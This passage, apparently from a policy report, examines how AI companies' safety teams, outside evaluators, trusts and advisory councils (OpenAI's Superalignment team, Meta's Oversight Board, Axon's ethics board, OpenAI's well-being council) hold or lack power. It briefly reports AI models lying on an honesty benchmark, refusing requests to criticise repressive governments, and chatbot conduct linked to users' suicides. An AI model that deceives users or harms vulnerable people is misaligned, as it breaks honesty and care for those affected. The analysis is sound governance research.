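A law could give evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw. Amodei now lists embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December 2026, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The bill would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so the evaluators would work for an institution that could act on their evidence.

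Government evaluators would need to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and an administration that wanted faster progress could tell them to look less closely. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace merely holds steady, Anthropic would make about three years' worth of progress in that time at the 2024–2025 rate.

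## Control of money and computing power at OpenAI's Superalignment team and Meta's Oversight Board

Evaluators, safety officers and safety researchers all need money, staff and computing power, and a company that controls these can weaken their work without overruling them. In 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, but OpenAI's managers kept control of the chips, and the team lasted ten months. Meta has paid more than $280 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Meta's social networks. Meta cannot take the money back, and the board is still deciding cases six years after it selected its first ones.

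### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They hoped to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one. The plan depended on getting vast amounts of computing power to scale up the automated researcher's work.

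The computing pledge appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, Leike and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, they pledged the same share, this time "over the next four years", to the wider problem of aligning superintelligence.

The words "secured to date" seem to set the pledge at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had bought or contracted for by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge was for 20. If OpenAI went on to use 1,000 units over the next four years, the team's share would be 2%. A more generous reader might expect a fifth of everything OpenAI would have during those years, or 200 units in this example.

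The timing was unclear too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute, so their computing use might also have counted toward the commitment. In the summer of 2024, after the team was disbanded, Sam Altman restated the commitment on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That is much easier to meet, because it includes work such as filtering harmful requests to a chatbot, which does little to control a superintelligence.

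### Refused requests and the end of the team

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed each team's computing budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions. In April 2026, Tech Brew cited The New Yorker's finding that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

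That falls far short of the pledge on most readings. But it would fit the early years of a schedule that left most of the computing power to the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team in the first year. The pledge was worded loosely enough that the company could argue it never broke the literal promise. This would be a poor defence of its good faith, since it refused even modest requests.

The team did complete some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Five said access to chips worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another said the team had struggled from the start. Several blamed the loss of Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win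 an argument over chips.

In mid-May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned at almost the same time. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes Leike as saying that he and the company's leaders had disagreed about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had numbered about 25 people, and reassigned those who remained. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left the company by late August, including a co-founder, John Schulman.

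Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can spot problems sooner and have more chance of fixing them, but once alignment researchers are spread across other teams, it is much harder to tell how much computing power their work receives.

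### Why nobody could enforce the pledge

OpenAI pledged the chips to the Superalignment team on its website, not in a contract. Leike was an employee, so he could ask for chips, complain or resign. Sutskever was a director until November 2023 but had only one vote on a board of six. A majority of the directors could have ordered management to reserve the chips, but there is no sign that anyone proposed this.

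Even a determined board would have struggled to check the promise. OpenAI had not defined the 20%, and its announcement did not state how much computing power the company had secured. The people who knew most also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Kahn's sources still insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both.

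OpenAI could easily have made the pledge checkable by stating how many hours of computing time the team would get each quarter, and on which chips, and by sending the usage records to an independent director. The board could then have passed a resolution barring managers from reallocating those hours without its consent. Managers would have lost some flexibility, but a safety team gets very little from a pledge if managers can move the chips whenever a product needs them.

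### Pledges of resources in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Anthropic and Accenture have each said they expect to invest $1 billion or more in evaluation, but they have not promised to do so, and they could count many kinds of work as evaluation. Anthropic now publishes accounts as a listed company, but nothing obliges it to report this spending separately.

OpenAI currently uses computing power to monitor its internal training and tests equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses, but management could reduce this amount. It is easier to check than the 2023 pledge because the outside assessors on site examine the monitoring systems. They could notice a large cut but not reverse it.

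The strongest commitment, though it specifies no amount, is the OpenAI Foundation's right under the 2025 restructuring terms to the resources it reasonably needs from OpenAI Group. A safety team would benefit more from this right than from another unenforceable 20% pledge, provided the Foundation's directors were willing to use it on the team's behalf.

### Money that Meta cannot take back

Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust for its Oversight Board in October 2019. Like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, it is a Delaware purpose trust. The Oversight Board's trust owns a company that employs the board's staff and signs contracts with its members. Meta contributed $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. When the Oversight Board announced the second contribution, it said that Meta cannot revoke the money and that the trustees can use it only for the board's work.

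The version of the trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2025) published after a December amendment lets Meta swap the trust's assets for others that the trustees judge to be worth as much. The trust's investment plan also needs Meta's approval. But the trustees and the board's own leaders control spending, so no executive at Meta can divert the money to a product. The Superalignment team never had this kind of budget authority over its allocation.

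That authority covers only the money already paid in. The agreement doesn't oblige anyone to contribute more, apart from an exception in the provisions on trustees' liability. Under the bylaws published in June 2025, Meta agreed to fund the trust upfront for at least six years and to use the trust's annual reports when deciding on later funding (Oversight Board, 2025).

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Meta also told members that it might stop paying after 2028, and staff expected another round of layoffs. In May 2026, board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the board's operations through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through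 2028* cites a Reuters figure of $13 million, less than a tenth of the 2022 contribution. Carozza's announcement is compatible with Platformer's report because it promised nothing beyond 2028.

The board could try to separate from Meta. Platformer describes one option, in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The trust's purpose is broad enough to allow this, since it covers decisions about content on "one or more online platforms". However, the trustees need Meta's consent to form a company or move the money to another trust, so Meta can probably block such a plan even though it cannot take its money back.

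### Who chooses the members and the trustees

The board has between 11 and 40 members, who serve up to three terms of three years each. Several are law professors, including Carozza, who teaches at Notre Dame. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then chose the other original members with them. Now a committee of the board finds candidates, the whole board votes on them, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority.

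Oversight Board members have strong protection from dismissal. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records that people consulted on the plans worried that the company would hold the power to remove members, so the charter gave that power to the trustees. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a decision about content. Members' pay doesn't depend on how they rule. They can therefore displease the company and keep both their post and their salary, which puts them in a far better position than Leike's.

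The trustees themselves are more exposed to Meta's control. Meta appoints the three to six individual trustees and chooses their chair. Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists several distinguished trustees, including the Yale law professor Robert Post and Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court who now teaches at Oxford. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one. The December 2025 amendment appears to have lengthened the period after renewal from six months to twelve.

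Meta can remove a trustee without cause during 18 of the 36 months in a renewed term. The trustees cannot interfere in cases, which limits what Meta could gain by replacing them. But they approve the budget, decide on new members and request more money from Meta, and these powers are good reasons to want trustees whom Meta cannot dismiss. Anthropic's trust does better here because its trustees choose their own successors.

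### Binding rulings and optional recommendations

People who disagree with Meta's decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process. The board chooses its cases, usually those that could affect many other posts. Meta can also refer cases to the board and ask it for policy advice. Meta's obligations depend on the kind of document the board issues.

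| What the board issues | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|
| Ruling on an individual post | Carry it out within seven days, unless that could break the law |
| Same ruling, for identical posts in a similar context | Apply it if Meta decides it has the technical and operational capacity |
| Recommendation or policy advisory opinion | Consider it and reply publicly within 60 days |
| Research report or public statement | Nothing |

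The charter published by the Oversight Board (2023) describes the board's rulings on posts as binding. The trust agreement, which prevails if the two documents conflict, commits Meta only to an intention to follow the board's decisions on content. Meta might therefore be able to argue that the rulings do not legally bind it. So far the difference has not mattered, since Meta has upheld the rulings, according to the board's own report as summarised in Particle News' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*.

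Meta also cannot easily take the power away. It can amend the bylaws' section on its own obligations, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members to remove an authority it has already granted. Changing the charter requires Meta's agreement and majorities of both the board and the trustees.

The board's right to information is weaker. Meta must provide what the board reasonably needs for a case, but Meta decides whether a request for additional information is reasonable. It can also refuse on legal, privacy or technical grounds. Under the bylaws, the board cannot review content on WhatsApp or Messenger, private messages on Instagram, items for sale on Marketplace, or Meta's decisions about intellectual property.

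Between 2020 and 2025 the board made more than 300 recommendations. Meta implemented about 75% of them, a good record for advice it was free to ignore. Some of the advice had visible effects. After a 2022 ruling about protests in Iran, Instagram posts containing a slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29%, according to mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025).

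The percentage is hard to interpret, though, because the board was reporting on its own work and counted a clearer notice to users the same as a major change of policy. A company will tend to accept more of the cheap recommendations than the expensive ones. Members who want their advice followed may also avoid asking for changes that Meta is sure to reject.

### The change of content policy in January 2025

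Meta did not need the Oversight Board's agreement to make major changes to its content moderation on January 7, 2025. It announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, including what people may post about immigrants and transgender people, and limited most automated enforcement to serious violations.

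Meta could have asked the board for a policy advisory opinion before changing its rules, but it did not have to ask or to follow the answer. In April 2025, months after the new rules took effect, the board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure, and recommended that the company assess their effects on human rights.

The change also affected the board's binding rulings. Under the charter, members judge each post by Meta's own content policies and values, so they have less basis for ordering a post's removal when Meta decides to permit posts of that kind. They must also pay particular attention to human rights norms on free expression when they review a removal. The board is therefore better able to resist Meta when the company removes too many posts than when it decides to remove fewer.

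Meta can still make serious mistakes under its own rules, and the board often has to criticise them from outside the appeals process. In October 2026 it publicly faulted Meta for wrongly acting against political accounts in the United States and Brazil (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026). The board planned a pilot in 2026 to review decisions about whole accounts, which would let it review more of these mistakes.

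### AI-generated posts and AI models

The board can rule on AI-generated posts. On September 17, 2026, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video of a female campaigner (Meta, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, 2026). In a case about deceptive content during a conflict, it ruled that Meta should not have left up a post without a "High Risk AI" label. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* also urges Meta to write separate rules for AI-generated content. Meta must label that post but can decline to write the rules.

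The board has no power over Meta's AI models. Its charter limits it to a list of powers that all concern content, so it cannot delay a model's release, order a test or inspect training data. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) summarises the board's research on models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as requests to criticise more democratic ones. The board called on companies to be more transparent and uphold human rights standards, but it had no more authority over Meta's models than over Google's.

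Meta probably found it easier to grant the Oversight Board binding powers because a ruling to restore or delete one post has almost no effect on its revenue. Delaying an AI model, by contrast, could cost a developer a great deal. The board is good evidence that a company can bind itself to obey outsiders on a narrow matter for years, but much weaker evidence that a company would do so for its most valuable decisions.

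### Protecting a safety team's resources

A company could still fund safety research the way Meta funds its Oversight Board, by paying money into a trust. The trust would hire researchers and rent computing power, so executives could not cut the budget when a product needed chips. It should hold money rather than chips because chips become outdated quickly. To avoid having to renew the funding repeatedly, as Meta does, the company could pay in enough for the trust's investment returns to cover its spending. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, a team costing $20 million a year would need an endowment of $500 million.

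Besides money, the trust would need a contract guaranteeing access to the company's newest models, because alignment researchers need to study them and can't buy them elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation already has a fortune and a right to use OpenAI Group's models and engineers, although its safety committee has no known full-time staff. If the Foundation hired its own alignment team, it could give those researchers the secure resources that Leike and Sutskever never had.

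## Advisory councils that companies may overrule

Meta's Oversight Board has its own funding and the power to overrule the company on individual posts. Most outside experts who advise technology companies have no such funding or power. Google, Axon, OpenAI and xAI have all taken on such advisers. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, isn't a frontier developer, but its ethics board left by far the fullest public record of its advice and the company's responses.

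### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to consider difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The announcement gave them no right to see products or documents, and Google did not promise to respond to their advice.

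Acquisti declined his seat four days later, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the petition. On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google added a note to the top of the announcement saying that the council could not function as intended and was over.

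The council ended before it had given any public advice, so it is poor evidence about whether advice works. Its closure does show how easily a company can dissolve an advisory body, since Google only had to edit a blog post. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought the council would have failed anyway. In a passage quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, she called a seat on it "an unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that members could understand everything Google was doing in four meetings a year. Her point about time is hard to dispute, since even full-day meetings would have given members only four days a year for all of Google's work on AI.

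### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon's board was much better equipped. Its 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and its chair was Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University. Members saw products early, and Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) describes an "unparalleled view" of what companies like Axon were making and considering making next. The board also published reports. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports Friedman as saying that the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing a plan such as armed drones. But the members knew they were "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before.

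For several years the arrangement seemed to work. Axon kept facial recognition off its body cameras, withdrew a new tool for collecting social media data, and supported laws to control licence-plate readers. It also changed how it deployed its high-speed plate scanners after the board warned that they could be used to track people, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*.

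Axon then asked the board to assess Project Ion, a plan to put Tasers on drones for situations where police might otherwise fire a gun. During a review that lasted more than a year, members quickly ruled out some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests, but took the main proposal seriously. Those with police experience described people who had been shot and might have lived if officers had carried a less lethal weapon that worked at a distance. Others feared that police would use force more often if they could do so remotely, and that the country's 18,000 law enforcement agencies varied too much in quality to be trusted with the technology. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, but set out the controls it would want if Axon ran one anyway. Friedman said the board never got a chance to explain the vote to Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive.

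On June 2, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a far larger plan for Axon to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance to trigger their use. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and Friedman said he "begged" Smith to consult it first. On June 6, nine of the 12 members announced their resignations. They included Mecole Jordan-McBride, a Chicago community organiser who had voted for the pilot, so the protest extended beyond the members who had voted against it and been ignored.

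### What the resignations achieved

Axon paused the project, and MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported the pause and the resignations together. It is less clear that the resignations caused the pause. The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers* dates Axon's decision to Sunday, June 5, the day before the members published their statement. Axon may have known that the resignations were coming, or it may have been reacting to the wider outcry. Axon said it had announced the drone to start a conversation, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), although its own board had already been having a similar discussion for more than a year.

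The pause was brief. By January 2023 Axon was expected to discuss drones in schools at its conference in Las Vegas. That April it wrote that it still saw long-term opportunities for robots carrying less-lethal weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. But Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that it had no such drone for sale and was still in the early stages of research. The resignations probably helped to delay the product, but they didn't persuade Smith to give it up.

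Axon has since moved further into the drone business. Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*, reports a $1.2 billion deal that makes Axon the only seller of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. The deal would give Axon a ready way to sell a Taser drone if it built one, but it is not evidence that Axon plans to arm Skydio's drones. The resignations also did not constrain other companies. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* describes another company's drones, which are due to go into schools in three US states in the 2026–27 school year.

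The public also lost a well-informed source. Three months after the resignations, Axon (2022) announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls the council independent but put one of its vice presidents in charge of it. A year later, The Markup found that the council was advising on a limited number of products a year and had no public reports or operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports had also disappeared from the site. But the former members published their analysis of the Taser drone in January 2023 with the Policing Project at New York University.

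The board's best-known success was also temporary. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that search for the faces of about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. The trial may be consistent with the 2019 advice, which was that facial recognition wasn't yet reliable enough to justify its use. But Friedman wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations behind its change of position, and he now had to ask through the press.

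### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025, with eight members. Most of its members study how technology affects mental health, including Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech and David Mohr of Northwestern University. By June 2026 OpenAI listed six members, without explaining the change.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council whose members advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI through regular check-ins and recurring meetings. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement did not mention any right for members to see test results, publish their advice or receive a reply. Some members had already influenced smaller decisions as informal advisers while OpenAI was developing parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it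 choose which controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages that warn parents when a teenager seems to be in distress.

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, a feature that became known as adult mode. OpenAI briefed the council on it in January 2026. All the members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had told them that it planned to go ahead anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode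 reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reports that all eight members objected.

The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI planned to use AI to estimate users' ages, and at one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to adult mode.

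OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, gives several reasons. Models trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain, and when engineers used data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* credits employees and investors and leaves the council out.

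The council got the result it wanted, but there is little sign that its advice was the cause. OpenAI heard the objections in January and kept working on the feature for about two months. The council may have had more influence on OpenAI's stated plan to study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, since those effects were the council's main concern. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that adult mode still had no launch date.

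### Dan Hendrycks at xAI

A company can also have a single outside adviser instead of a council. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI when Elon Musk launched the company in July 2023. To avoid a conflict of interest, he took a salary of one dollar and no equity. He would therefore lose almost no money by resigning, which removes one common reason for advisers to keep quiet. He has no publicly known power to delay a release.

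Hendrycks's influence on xAI's safety policy is visible but hard to measure. The risk management framework xAI published in August 2025 uses MASK, a benchmark he helped create, to test whether the company's models are honest. Under that framework, xAI could accept a model for release if it lied in fewer than half of the benchmark's tests, which is a lenient limit. An adviser might well have persuaded the company to adopt a good test without having much say over the pass mark. xAI might also have chosen MASK without him.

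In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had only his word for this until the company published some results the following month, and his reputation made his assurance useful to xAI. It is unclear whether he was still advising the company in late 2026.

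### The argument for taking a seat

Companies rarely offer outsiders a veto, so a researcher who turns down an advisory seat usually ends up with no role. A seat can provide access that outsiders lack. Axon's advisory board learned of products while Axon could still change them easily, and it shared some of what it learned with lawmakers and the public.

Advice is also most persuasive before a company has decided. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an adviser can have real authority over a manager who knows little about a question and trusts the adviser's aims. Managers at a company that sells to police forces may know little about how its products affect people who are stopped and searched, and an ethics board can tell them.

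Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could also be the independent ally that part-time directors need inside the company. It would have a direct line to the directors' risk committee and could receive reports from whistleblowers. It usually couldn't force the directors to act, but they could act on what it told them. None of the four companies is known to have given its advisers such a line. Anthropic's trustees reportedly advised the company on limiting the release of Mythos, and it may have followed their advice. They have the advantage of also choosing directors.

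Council members can also threaten to resign. A well-known expert who leaves in protest tells the public that something is wrong, and a company might change its plans to avoid that. The threat works only if managers believe it and care about the damage. Friedman's pleas before the June 2022 announcement did not stop Smith, although a company that had worked with the board for years should have foreseen that members might leave.

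### The charge that advisers lend credibility

Critics answer that a company gains from its advisers' reputations whether or not it listens to them. They usually call this "ethics washing", a term that Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who opposed James's appointment, used about Google's council. On this view, an adviser who stays is implicitly endorsing the company, because the public sees distinguished names beside a product and assumes that those people could have stopped it.

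Relying on advisers can also make other people less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that if a company's other teams count on an ethics board to assess risks, they may assess them less thoroughly themselves, which is dangerous if the board has time only for a quick check. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks that appointed chief risk officers may have had the same problem.

Some people who served on or assisted Axon's advisory board later shared part of this criticism. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who assisted the board, called it "very problematic" that the public relies on companies to set up bodies to address the harms of their own products. Ryan Calo, a former member, said that law needs to be "a backstop" because commercial pressure can easily override ethics. Both remarks are compatible with the board having done some good while it lasted. Friedman said that members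 had often been attacked for working with Axon, and that after they resigned, several people in civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to tell him that the members had been right both to do the work and to stop.

### Advice followed and advice that coincided

A company may do what its advisers wanted for other reasons, so the useful test of their influence is whether it gave up something it had planned to do. Google's council gave no public advice, and Hendrycks's advice to xAI is private, so the evidence comes from Axon and OpenAI.

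| Advice | What the company did | Its other known reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Keep facial recognition off body cameras (Axon, 2019) | Complied, then began a trial in 2025 | The technology had technical limits |
| Withdraw a tool for collecting social media data (Axon) | Withdrew it | None known |
| Limit the use of licence-plate scanners to track people (Axon) | Changed how it deployed them | None known |
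| Do not pilot Taser drones (Axon, 2022) | Announced a larger plan, then paused it | Public criticism |
| Adjust parental controls and alerts (OpenAI, 2025) | Used the advice | It wanted the controls to work |
| Do not launch adult mode (OpenAI, 2026) | Continued for two months, then shelved it | Technical problems, staff and investor objections |

Facial recognition is a weaker example than it first appears. Smith said at the time that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technological limitations on body cameras, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Axon therefore gave up a product that didn't yet work well and returned to it when the company thought it did. The board still deserves some credit, because companies often sell products that don't work well.

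The social media tool and the plate scanners are better evidence that advice can change a decision. The accounts come from former members, who may overrate their influence, but they repeated most of these claims in a resignation statement that attacked Axon, when they had little reason to flatter it.

Advice failed when the chief executive had already committed himself. In a book published in 2019, three years before the board's vote, Smith imagined a Taser drone preventing a shooting at a daycare centre, and Friedman called the drone "one of his dreams". Altman publicly announced adult mode three months before OpenAI briefed its council on it. The argument about persuading people before their positions harden is sound, but in both cases the advice came too late. Advisers have the least influence over the decisions a chief executive feels most strongly about, which are often the ones that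 most need a check.

The criticism that advisory councils lend companies credibility applies to some councils more than others. Google gained almost nothing from its council, which damaged the company's reputation within days. Axon's board could publish its disagreements, so the public could learn something from its members' willingness to stay, and when members left, they withdrew their endorsement. The criticism applies more to OpenAI's council, whose unanimous opposition to a planned product became known through a newspaper investigation. Without that investigation, people would have seen eight well-being experts attached to the company without knowing that all eight opposed a product it was preparing to launch.

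Resigning can correct that impression, but an adviser can do it only once, and it removes a critic from the council. Advisers could ask for better terms before they join. The most useful terms would be a right to publish their advice after a short delay and a written reply from the company, like the one Meta owes its Oversight Board. They could also ask to be consulted before the chief executive announces a product. Axon's board had a similar rule. Smith broke it, but the rule let members point to a specific broken promise when they left.

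## Which roles held by researchers carry which powers

Paul Christiano has led alignment research at OpenAI, served as a trustee at Anthropic, evaluated models for the US government and joined OpenAI's safety committee. His formal powers depended on the post he held. The table compares eight kinds of post, with one researcher as an example of each. Some of these researchers have since left, and their rows describe the post as it was when they held it. "Shared" means the holder has one vote in a group that holds the power.

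| Role and researcher | Appointment and removal power | Release veto | Information right | Budget authority | Who can remove the holder | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director: Helen Toner, OpenAI, until 2023 | Shared | Shared, through a board vote | Yes, to company records | Shared, through a board vote | Not investors; otherwise unknown | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Safety committee chair: Zico Kolter, OpenAI | Shared, over the business's directors | Shared | Yes, to what the business's directors see | Shared; the Foundation can claim staff and computing power | The Foundation's board | Committee twice formally requested a delay |
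| Committee member with an observer seat: Paul Christiano, OpenAI | Shared, over the business's directors | Shared | Committee can demand reports; observer terms unknown | Shared, as for the chair | The Foundation's board | None known |
| Trustee: Christopher Stubbs, Anthropic | Shared, over four of seven directors | Shared, over some Risk Reports only | Yes, with exceptions | No, but can ask for resources | Other trustees, when a one-year term ends; earlier removal unknown | Trust has elected directors; no refusal known |
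| Safety officer: Jared Kaplan, Anthropic, appointed 2024 | Not as officer; shares the founders' vote | Probably, alongside the chief executive | Yes, under company policy | No | Probably the chief executive | No refusal known |
| Research team leader: Jan Leike, OpenAI, until 2024 | No | No | No, only what the job provides | No; had a promise he could not enforce | Management | None; he resigned |
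| Outside evaluator: Ajeya Cotra, METR | No | No | By contract | Only over METR's own money | METR; a company can probably end its access | METR published its disagreements with Anthropic |
| Council member: Munmun De Choudhury, OpenAI, appointed 2025 | No | No | None known | None known | Presumably OpenAI; terms unknown | Council opposed adult mode |

Anthropic's safety officer may be able to stop a release alone, depending on how one reads the company's policy. Everyone else with a veto needs colleagues to agree. OpenAI hasn't published its safety committee's voting rule. If the committee has five members and follows Delaware's usual rule for committees, three members make a quorum and two of those three can decide. Kolter and Christiano could then halt a release at a three-member meeting, but would need a third vote if all five attended.

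Kolter has a better claim to information than Christiano, although their two rows look almost the same. The California Attorney General's memorandum lets the committee's chair attend every meeting of the business's board and see its papers. It has no similar provision for other directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, and the OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano only as a non-voting observer. The memorandum named Kolter as chair only as of the restructuring, so his rights would pass to any successor. A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, may also affect these rights. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

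The people who work on safety full-time have the least protection. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it cited a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). A California employer can usually dismiss staff without proving such a breach. More senior posts can change quickly too. In July, Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) said that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. Such an executive may command more staff and computing power than a head of safety, but also has to answer for delays in releasing models.

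An evaluator's powers depend almost entirely on its contract. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of whether criminals could retrain the model to be dangerous. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its October statement about the review. In 2026, Anthropic could redact METR's evidence but not veto its conclusions, so METR's researchers had much more freedom to disagree in public than they had with OpenAI, despite having the same job title.

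### A serious hazard one week before launch

Suppose tests on a Monday show that a finished model reliably helps novices make a known biological weapon and that its safeguards often fail. The launch is scheduled for the following Monday, and the chief executive wants to go ahead. None of the companies has published a timetable for such a dispute, so the times here are estimates.

At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review group. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fast track for urgent cases, so the group could advise within a day or two. The chief executive can reject this advice, but he would have to maintain that the safeguards were good enough, since the framework forbids releasing such a model otherwise. He might also argue that a rival had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. The framework then lets OpenAI relax its own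 safeguards, but only if it admits this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

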